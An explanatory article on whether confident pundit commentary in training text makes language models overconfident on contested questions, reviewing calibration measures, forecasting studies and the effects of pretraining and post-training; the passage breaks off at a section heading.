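# Does overconfident web commentary make AI models overconfident on contested questions?

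## What overconfidence is and where a model's confidence can come from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text. Much of that text is commentary in which pundits, experts and journalists interpret disputed matters or predict how they will turn out, often expressing little doubt. A model asked about a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree at the time, will produce a probability. It is not obvious where that probability comes from, or whether the commentators' certainty affects it.

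In the spring of 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before June. Polymarket is a prediction market, so its prices serve as rough probabilities of future events. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) put the question to three models whose training data ended before the outcome. All three gave "yes" a probability between 0.91 and 0.95, reasoning that a papal funeral calls for formal dress. The crypto publication Bankless later reported that the market paid out on "no". A fourth model, whose training data ran past the outcome, gave "yes" a probability of 0.33.

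Khandoga and colleagues attribute the 90-odd percent figures to the English-language text the models learned from, which often shows heads of state wearing suits at funerals but says little about what any Ukrainian would have known, that Zelenskyy's military clothing had been a deliberate political statement since February 2022. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they do not report whether the models had news articles in their context when they gave those figures. It would fit about as well if the models give high probabilities on every subject, or if 93% was a reasonable forecast that happened to fail, as about one in fourteen such forecasts should. The agreement among three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them share their training data. None of these explanations depends on a columnist having been sure about the suit.

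### Measuring overconfidence

A single failed forecast cannot separate these explanations, because calibration is a property of many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability prove true. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. Being calibrated is also different from being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that gives every answer a 70% probability and gets 70% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its probabilities which answers to trust.

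Two measures come up constantly in this field. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. For the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the forecasts into $M$ groups by probability, takes the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each group $B_m$ by its size:

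$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}(B_m) - \text{average forecast}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true. The calibration gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, which is also the ECE because all ten forecasts are in one group. Each of the seven hits has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three misses has a squared error of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25. If the model had given all ten a 70% chance, the score would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

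| Forecasts on ten events, of which seven happen | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 50% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the seven that happen, 10% on the other three | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The overconfident and underconfident forecasters score equally badly on both measures, so only the sign of the gap shows which is which. The last row shows a weakness of ECE, because the forecaster who told the events apart almost perfectly has a worse ECE than the one who said 70% all ten times. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, anyone can push ECE towards zero by always quoting the average. This does not work with the Brier score, which is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

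A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty reflects how evenly the outcomes divide. For the ten forecasts at 90%, this gives 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25. Overconfidence accounts for only 0.04 of that score, and the other 0.21 is there because the forecasts don't distinguish the seven events that happened from the three that didn't.

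A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions and compared them with a baseline that always predicts the overall share of "yes" outcomes. The models were given only the question, with no articles or market price. On questions settled from mid-2025 on, the baseline scored 0.216 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.1, the only one of four Claude models whose training data ended before all of those questions were over, scored 0.183, which is a real but small improvement for a model trained on so much text.

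Ten forecasts are also far too few to judge calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each, seven or fewer will happen about 7% of the time by luck. Luck would almost never produce only seventy out of a hundred. Larger samples give mixed results for very confident forecasts. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, and found that answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time, depending on the model. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), on a different set of market questions, found that OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

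The Kalshi test also shows how easily measurements of confidence can go wrong. Nel asked for a yes or no and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It appears to have reported confidence in whichever answer it had picked, so a firm "no" was counted as a firm "yes". This makes its ECE and Brier score in the study unusable. The error rates above are more reliable because they count wrong answers.

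### Too sure, or leaning the wrong way

Directional bias is a consistent lean towards one outcome, and it can occur with or without overconfidence. A model might give 90% to half its questions, of which 70% come true, and 10% to the other half, of which 30% come true. Its forecasts and the outcomes both average 50%, so it has no directional bias, but it is overconfident at both ends. Another model might give 65% to events that happen 80% of the time, which makes it biased towards "no" and too cautious. Moving every forecast closer to 50% would improve the first model's forecasts and worsen the second's.

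Commentary could cause either fault. If nearly every columnist picks the same winner, a model trained on their columns may lean towards that winner without being especially sure. If half the columnists are certain of one result and half of the other, a model that averaged their views would give each result about 50%, while one that adopted their certainty and settled on a side would give that side 95%. Over many questions, the second model might show no lean. When commentators are unanimous, certain and wrong, the two faults occur together, and we can't separate them using a single question.

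Researchers have measured models' leans towards particular outcomes separately from their accuracy. On 65 markets about whether one side in the Ukraine war would control a given place by a given date, Khandoga and colleagues found that models overestimated the probability of Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points, relative to the market price a week later. The figure rose to 3.4 points with English-language news and other material added. This systematic bias made up only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) ran four models on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term and found that they predicted ideologically divided decisions too often. This shows a lean towards one kind of outcome, but doesn't establish whether the models were also too sure of each prediction.

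### Where commentary can enter

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The result, before any further training, is a base model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail why there is reason to expect calibration from this process, even though it doesn't explicitly train for it. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% across a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict the text better if it shifted some probability away from the favoured answer on all those questions. Training tends to make simple improvements like this, so the gap should close. Base models are in fact well calibrated on trivia and simple mathematics.

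Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not that text is accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues say they would not expect calibration on questions built around common human misconceptions. A pending court case may be similar, because the corpus contains predictions of the ruling but not the ruling itself. If 95% of those predictions favor the same result, a model that fits the text well has some reason to give that result a 95% probability, whatever the real chances are. This extends Nakkiran and colleagues' argument to forecasting, which their experiments did not cover.

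At this stage, a model's confidence can come from the style of its training text as well as the content. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. If so, a model's stated confidence of 90% in an answer about an election might come more from how people use the phrase "90% sure" than from anything written about elections. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) investigates this by comparing the influence of training text about the topic with that of text about being confident.

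Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or scored tasks. Commentary may influence the model less directly at this stage, because the people who write or rate the answers may like the assured voice of a good op-ed, and the model may drift towards it. But most of the causes of overconfidence that researchers suspect at this stage have nothing to do with commentary. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that post-training tends to harm calibration even while it raises accuracy, and that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is the better policy. Such pressures apply to chemistry and trivia as much as to elections, so a model that was overconfident for this reason alone should be overconfident on every subject.

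Retrieval means giving the model articles or other documents when it answers. It is the only source of confidence that an outsider can add or remove at will. Asking the same model the same question with and without the documents shows their effect, and Khandoga and colleagues built their Ukraine study on this comparison. Doing the same for pretraining would require training another model, which is expensive, so evidence about what models absorbed from commentary in pretraining is mostly indirect.

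### Stated confidence and sampled confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in more than one way. Verbalized confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that the model states in words or numbers. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled confidence by drawing fifty answers to each question with some randomness, and mostly used a second model to group equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

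Sampled and verbalized confidence can differ widely. A model asked fifty times whether a court will reverse a decision might answer "yes, with 70% confidence" every time. Its sampled confidence is then 100% and its verbalized confidence is 70%. If courts reverse in 70% of such cases, the verbalized confidence is calibrated, but the sampled confidence is far too high. If instead 35 of the 50 answers were "yes", each with "95%" attached, the sampled confidence of 70% would be right and the verbalized confidence would be far too high.

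Part of the explanation is that pretraining directly shapes how often a model gives each answer, while a stated confidence number is generated text that follows its own patterns. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) located one internal signal that tracks whether an answer is correct and another that tracks the confidence the model states. The two signals were nearly unrelated as directions in the model's internal representation, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. A model can therefore have the information needed for a calibrated answer without reflecting it in the number it gives the user.

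Researchers disagree about whether sampled or verbalized confidence is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and shows that which measure looks better calibrated can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the verbalized confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The distinction between the two measures matters for the question about commentary because the theory of why pretraining should calibrate a model concerns sampled confidence, while the suit forecasts and most other forecasting results use verbalized confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test verbalized confidence.

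### Which contested questions allow scoring

Every measure so far needs an outcome, such as a court ruling, an election result or a repeated experiment. Many contested questions never get one, and the same dispute often includes questions of both kinds. On June 30, 2026, in *Trump v. Barbara*, the US Supreme Court struck down President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. Predictions about whether the order would fall could be scored, and the commentators were right. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) recalls a Washington Post analysis that rated the administration's chances as extremely low. Predictions of how many justices would accept the longstanding reading of the Fourteenth Amendment could also be scored, and the answer, five, surprised several legal experts who spoke to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.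 But the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Upheld Birthright Citizenship, but Ruling Should Have Been Unanimous* (2026) claims that the ruling should have been unanimous, and if a model put 90% on that claim, no event would ever show whether 90% was too high. Comparing the model's answer with a poll of law professors would only measure how closely it agreed with them.

Even when a question can be scored, the answer can depend on its wording. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked separately about two sets of tariffs that the Supreme Court was reviewing, because the legal arguments differed, and its forecasters at first gave them different odds. Polymarket's question did not distinguish between them. According to Bankless, Zelenskyy wore a black suit of a nontraditional cut before June, but the suit market still resolved to "no". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the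 Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that a follow-up market drew $242 million in trading and first resolved to "yes" when he wore something similar, then flipped to "no" after nine days of disputes. The models that gave 93% may have been roughly right about what he would wear but wrong about whether it counted as a suit.

Once an outcome is public, it can reach a model through new training data or retrieved text, so a "forecast" made afterwards may only be recall. This is called leakage. To avoid it, the National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published three legal AI tools' predictions in a pending case before the Court ruled. The choice of questions can also mislead, because even a calibrated forecaster would look overconfident on a set made up only of questions with surprising outcomes.

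The best-controlled experiment would train two models on text that differs only in how certain its commentators sound, then compare the models' forecasts. Nobody appears to have run it, and three views are still possible. The first is that models learn commentators' confidence from the text and reproduce it on the questions those commentators discuss. The second is that models have a general tendency toward overconfidence, which would be just as strong on subjects pundits have never discussed. The third is that models are too cautious on contested questions.

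## The view that models absorb the confidence of commentators

The argument is that public commentary on disputed matters is more confident than it is accurate, and that pretraining rewards a model for reproducing that commentary, including its confidence. The probabilities a model gives on contested questions therefore follow what people have asserted, regardless of what actually happens in such cases. The legal commentator Sarah Isgur has expressed this view about predictions of Supreme Court rulings, but the argument is not specific to law.

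Suppose a model's training text includes 100 articles about a pending dispute. Ninety flatly predict outcome X, and ten flatly predict the opposite. Suppose also that when commentators line up like this, the outcome they favor happens 70% of the time, so a calibrated forecaster would give X a 70% chance. In pretraining, each time the model reaches the words where an author names the outcome, it incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave those words. If the model gives X a probability of $q$, its average penalty over the 100 articles is

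$$L(q) = -0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.9$, where it is 0.33, compared with 0.44 at $q = 0.7$. A model that had worked out the right forecast would be worse at predicting the articles, so training would push it towards 90%.

The 90% in this example is a share of articles, each written with complete certainty. That certainty is harmful because it hides how much doubt the writers had. If all 100 writers believed that X was 70% likely and said so, the model would learn to write "70%" and would be calibrated. If they instead rounded this up to "X will happen", the best-fitting model would give X a probability of nearly 100%.

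### How overconfident commentators are

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,361 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about twenty years. He told the Wharton business school's Knowledge at Wharton that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time, which is the figure used in the example above. But his experts gave those probabilities to a researcher, whereas a model learns from what experts publish. Tetlock has reason to think the published record is worse. He says the media flock to pundits who project confidence and tell a powerful story, and that these pundits are on average much worse forecasters than people who keep saying "on the other hand".

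In *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, Donaldson, Doubleday and three fellow students at Hamilton College sampled newspaper columns and Sunday talk-show transcripts from September 2007 to December 2008 and found 472 testable predictions by 26 columnists, politicians and officials. They rated the wording of each prediction from 1 (will not happen) to 5 (will happen), and found that "will" and "won't" were far more common than "probably" or "unlikely". Six of the 26 people did better than a coin flip, four did worse, and the other 16 were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

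The students' comparison with a coin flip understates accuracy, because they counted noncommittal predictions as failures. Newt Gingrich, the former House speaker, was right 13 times, wrong 5 times and noncommittal 5 times, and they found no significant difference between 13 out of 23 and a coin flip. When he took a side, he was right 13 times out of 18, or 72% of the time. Most of his predictions used the most extreme language on the scale. If "will" means something close to 100%, he was considerably better than a coin but still badly overconfident, and the absorption argument depends on that combination.

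The scores of individuals mean little because they rest on only about 18 predictions per person, many of them about the same election. Some predictions were also easy. For example, Maureen Dowd of the *New York Times* got credit for predicting that many American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time. The students also calculated the chance of getting exactly the observed number of correct predictions. The usual test uses the chance of getting that many or more, which is larger, so their method made it too easy for someone to count as better than a coin flip.

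Commentators may sound so sure partly because audiences reward confidence. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, gathered 1.6 million Twitter predictions about the 2012 baseball playoffs and classified them by the strength of the verb, counting "destroy" as confident but not "beat". After adjusting for factors such as account age, they estimated that calling every game correctly would bring a professional pundit about 3.5% more followers, and constant confidence almost 17% more. For amateurs, the figures were 7% and almost 20%. Since amateurs have no network or newspaper to please, Smith and Wooten conclude that the public wants confidence.

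These are correlations, and "destroy" may describe a bigger win rather than a more certain one. But if confident accounts attract more readers, people probably also quote and repost them more, which would make their share of a training corpus larger than their share of all accounts.

All three studies are old. Newer evidence mostly concerns professional forecasters, who are not typical commentators. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, asks economists for probabilities about growth and other indicators. According to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), these economists reported 53% confidence but were right only 23% of the time. They were overconfident but showed little bias toward optimism.

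The New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro reached a milder conclusion from the same survey. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes his analysis of forecasts from 1982 to 2022, which found overconfidence in forecasts made a year or two ahead. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that at shorter range the forecasters' stated uncertainty was on average in line with the size of their errors. The Berkeley researchers instead compared confidence with the share of correct forecasts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

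Confidence can also be a nearly useless guide to who is right. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts gave 384 ratings and their confidence in each, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.056. Some commentators do much better. Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, attaches a probability to each of its New Year forecasts and scores them in December. *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025) counts 19 right and 4 wrong, although it counts only whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

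The first step is therefore well supported for political experts and for economists forecasting more than a year ahead, and plausible for newspaper and television pundits. None of this research covers the blog posts and forum threads that also go into a training corpus, and some of those may be more cautious than newspaper columns.

### What else the text contains

The main objection is to the second step. A good text predictor also learns who said what and how matters ended, so it need not believe the average author. For thousands of past disputes, a corpus contains both the columns people wrote beforehand and the news reports they wrote afterwards. To predict the columns in the example, a model needs to know that 90% of them will say X. To predict the reports, it needs to know that in such cases X happens 70% of the time. The same penalty formula gives opposite verdicts on the two kinds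 of text:

| Average penalty | Model gives X 90% | Model gives X 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, 90% of which predict X | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Later reports, 70% of which announce X | 0.76 | 0.61 |

A model does best by learning both numbers and recognizing which kind of text it is reading. But the formula doesn't determine which number the model gives when a user asks for a probability. For a pending dispute, the reports don't exist yet, so the model would have to apply what it learned from earlier disputes. That is hard if there were few earlier disputes or if their outcomes were slow to arrive.

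Text does contain some of the necessary information. Swamy, Ritter and de Marneffe (2017), in *i have a feeling trump will win*, built a program that reads tweets and judges whether the writer expects a particular contender to win. It then gives each contender a score close to their share of the tweets that predict a winner, much like the absorbing forecaster in the example. The program worked fairly well, beating simple tweet counts and a measure of positive sentiment on nine of ten types of contest, including the Oscars and the 2016 presidential primaries.

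The program's ten highest scores in the primaries averaged 0.88, and eight of those ten candidates won. Ten cases are too few to show overconfidence. The two losses, Donald Trump's in Maine and Hillary Clinton's in Indiana, also surprised the press, and a program that forecasts by counting assertions cannot anticipate such upsets. But Swamy and colleagues could also score individual accounts on their past predictions about football's Ballon d'Or award. One account was right in 90% of ten predictions and another in 77% of thirteen. These samples are tiny, but they show that a reader of the text can recover track records as well as opinions.

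Models can also outdo the experts whose writing they learned from. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, published in 2024, models had to pick which of two abstracts reported the real finding. They were more often right when they assigned one version a much higher probability than the other. This gives the objection some support, but it shows only that confidence rises with accuracy, and the confidence could still be too high throughout. The researchers also inferred confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the text, while users usually see confidence expressed in words.

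Verbalized confidence looks less reassuring. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had three models answer science questions in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models claimed more confidence as experts and less as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. They had evidently learned how sure different people sound, as the objection says they should. Whether models weigh sources by reliability is a separate question.

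### Errors that models share

If models absorb the beliefs in their training text, models from different companies should make similar mistakes, because they learn from much the same web. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The prompts included each question and its background description, but no news articles. The models were already old when the study came out in May 2026.

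The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, against 0.084 for the Metaculus community. All three leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro also describes them as overconfident in the middle of the range, because events they put near 50% usually happened less often than that. This is the same bias towards "yes" rather than overconfidence, since a 50% forecast favours neither outcome.

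The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes to mean that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and since the outcome is the same for every model, it alone pushes the correlation up. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and independently pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. If half the events happen, the outcome $y$ has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast $p$ has a variance of 1/12. The correlation between their errors is

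$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(p)} = \frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12} = 0.75$$

Two random number generators would therefore appear to agree almost as much as the three models do. The models' forecasts contain some information about the outcomes, which lowers this baseline, so at least some of their agreement is probably real. A cleaner test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

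Leakage is another difficulty, because some questions closed as early as 2019. Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were both extremely confident and correct, and the correlation hardly changed. This filter works for checking the correlation, but the remaining 414 questions can't be used to judge overconfidence, because the filter removes confident successes and keeps confident failures.

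Real agreement among the models would be consistent with absorption but would not prove it. Spiro points out that the models might also share errors because their post-training or architecture is similar. Sensible forecasters also tend to miss the same upsets. *WorldCupArena* (2026) found that newer models backed the same favorite and failed together on unusual football results, but people who had never read a match preview could easily do the same.

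Spiro's comparison with human errors is more relevant. For each of five subjects, the table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded the share of questions that resolved "yes". The human figures are for the Metaculus community before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

| Subject | Questions before / after | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
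| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The models' column has a correlation of 0.87 with the earlier human column, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But this correlation is based on only five points and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). It falls to 0.55 without technology, which contributes 16 questions from before the launch. People and models were also scored against the same outcomes, so if unusually few of those 16 questions happened to resolve "yes", both would seem to have overestimated technology. After the launch the correlation was −0.28, which could easily be noise with so few questions.

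Even a solid match would not establish that models absorb commentators' confidence. The people in the table are Metaculus forecasters, who predicted much more accurately than the models, and pundits might have had quite different biases. The table also shows which way the forecasters leaned rather than how certain they were.

Spiro also tested whether models influence people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts moved slightly towards the answers the models later gave. The effect was not significant once Spiro accounted for movement towards the true outcome (p = 0.36). However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so people may still have copied models a little. Forecasts made before the launch are better for comparison, because people couldn't have copied ChatGPT then.

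### Sports forecasts

If models absorb commentators' confidence, the effect should show up in sports, where confident predictions are common. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 Americans predict National Football League games over the last ten weeks of the 2023 regular season. ChatGPT estimated that it would get 67.1% of its games right and got 66.4%. Bard estimated 65.7% and got 56.7%, a gap just short of statistical significance. The people were slightly underconfident, estimating 58.7% and getting 60.6%. Each chatbot made its predictions only once a week, so the study could have missed moderate overconfidence in ChatGPT.

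Newer models also seem reasonably calibrated on soccer. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in their probabilities for wins, draws and losses a day before the match, though probabilities in some ranges were miscalibrated. It averaged the forecasts of seven models before checking calibration, and averaging tends to make forecasts less extreme, so individual models may be more overconfident than this suggests. The models also reported their overall confidence, and the result they favored was right 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group of forecasts and 73.1% of the time in the highest-confidence group.

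Good calibration on football counts against the simplest version of absorption, in which plentiful confident commentary is enough to make a model overconfident. A defender could reply that sports text also contains many results and betting odds, which the model can learn from. Absorption would then be worst where commentary is plentiful and outcomes are rare, as with landmark court cases. This claim is more plausible than the original, but good calibration on football is not evidence for it.

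### Confidence on easy and hard tasks

People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Models show this effect too. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on general knowledge, reading, logic and other tasks. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but on the easier science and reading questions nearly all of them were underconfident.

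To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues told the models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The real probability came from official American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. When it had to be within twenty years, they gave 80.5%, while the real figure was 92.0%.

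The resemblance to people is only partial. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on science questions, but the confidence of the models they tested varied less with difficulty than human confidence does. In a further test, GPT-4o got 74% of one set of 100 factual questions right with an average confidence of 77%, and 31% of another set right with an average confidence of 87%.

Any forecaster whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will show the hard-easy effect, so models need not have picked it up from human writing. Someone who says "65%" to everything is overconfident when the true rate is 10% and underconfident when it is 90%, whatever they have read. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, came close to this on the life-table questions, where its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed as the questions got harder.

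The hardest of these questions ask how long strangers will live, which columnists don't predict, so commentary about them can't have caused the models' overconfidence there. Contested questions are usually hard too, and a model whose confidence falls too little as questions get harder would be overconfident on them even without any punditry. Overconfidence also isn't inevitable. On the life-table questions, the six ordinary chat models in the study averaged 66.5% confidence in guesses that had, on average, a 52.8% chance of being right. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence in guesses that had a 54.2% chance. Both groups presumably learned from much the same web text, so the text alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

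## The view that confidence is a general habit, unrelated to the subject

Post-training is one possible reason for the gap between chat models and reasoning models on the life-table questions. On the view that confidence is a general habit, post-training makes a model overconfident in whatever it answers, and the model expresses that confidence in stock phrases and round numbers learned from text on every subject. If it gives 95% on a pending court case, it gives roughly that figure on most questions, and would have given much the same figure if no columnist had mentioned the case.

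### Calibration before post-training

Base models provide some of the best evidence for this view. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of models' confidence, measured by sampling their answers. They tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics questions and two of general knowledge questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly.

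If learning from web text made models overconfident about everything, base models should have been overconfident on the general-knowledge sets, but they were calibrated. This was true even of SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so hard questions were not enough to cause overconfidence either. Small base models were as well calibrated as large ones. They made more mistakes, but their fifty answers to each question also varied more.

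This calibration depends on the model being able to predict, from the question alone, how often it would give each answer. Without that prediction, it can't become less confident in "Paris", because it has to lower the probability of every reply that would end up naming Paris, whether the reply starts with "It's" or "The capital of France". Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to make the prediction for base models of five sizes. Where the add-on predicted accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated.

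The condition usually isn't met when a model works through a problem before answering, because the model can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned about math problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the fifty attempts gave a different answer.

### What post-training changes

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a small model, Mistral 7B. The base version and a version further trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse calibrated.

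The likely reason is that these kinds of training reward different things. Training on example answers uses the same penalty as pretraining, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Training on preferences or scored tasks rewards whichever answers do best. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and that a right answer earns one point. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its expected score is

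$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. Training therefore pushes the model to give A every time, which raises its sampled confidence to 100% although A is still right only 70% of the time. Under the pretraining penalty, the best value of $q$ would have been 0.7. The same would happen if the chances were 55% and 45%, whatever the subject. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring doesn't reward calibration, but developers can use scoring rules that do.

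*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the layout of user messages and assistant replies in which people normally use these models. It tested six open models, each in base and post-trained versions, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects. The post-trained versions answered both with and without the chat format. The paper measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the letter of its answer.

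| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without chat format | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

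On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7.

Every model became less calibrated, but by very different amounts. Post-training alone added about 2 points to the ECE of the larger Llama model and 32 points to that of the smaller Gemma model. In the chat format, the smaller Gemma model was right 58% of the time and about as overconfident as it could be, since a model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.42 if it were completely certain of every answer. In all three families, the larger model's calibration worsened less. The habit's strength therefore seems to depend on the developer's training recipe and perhaps on model size, and it could be weaker in today's leading models, which are probably much larger.

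Users never see the probability a model assigns to an answer letter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented each of the four options separately and asked the model for the percentage chance that it was correct. A model that always said 100% would have an ECE of 0.75 on this test, because three of the four options are wrong. The base models averaged 0.39, the post-trained models 0.55, and the post-trained models in the chat format 0.61. Post-training clearly makes the problem worse, and the researchers conclude that it is the root cause, but the base models already had almost two-thirds of the final error. Part of that error may only reflect the base models' limited practice at rating answers on request. Even so, a model can evidently be well calibrated in how often it gives each answer and still state poorly calibrated percentages.

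The chat format may add to overconfidence because models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of four possible answers in turn, either in the user's message or as the model's earlier reply, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for answers in the model's reply, depending on how they asked, even though the model hadn't chosen them. Only one of the four answers could be correct, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's reply, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message. The effect also appeared on math problems, on questions about common misconceptions, and in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced.

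All these questions had objective answers, but an effect like this could inflate confidence on any subject. Someone who asks a chatbot who will win an election, and then how sure it is, might get too high a figure regardless of what columnists had written. The effect is less likely to explain overconfidence in studies that ask for a probability straight away, because the model has not yet given an answer.

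### Raters and assertive answers

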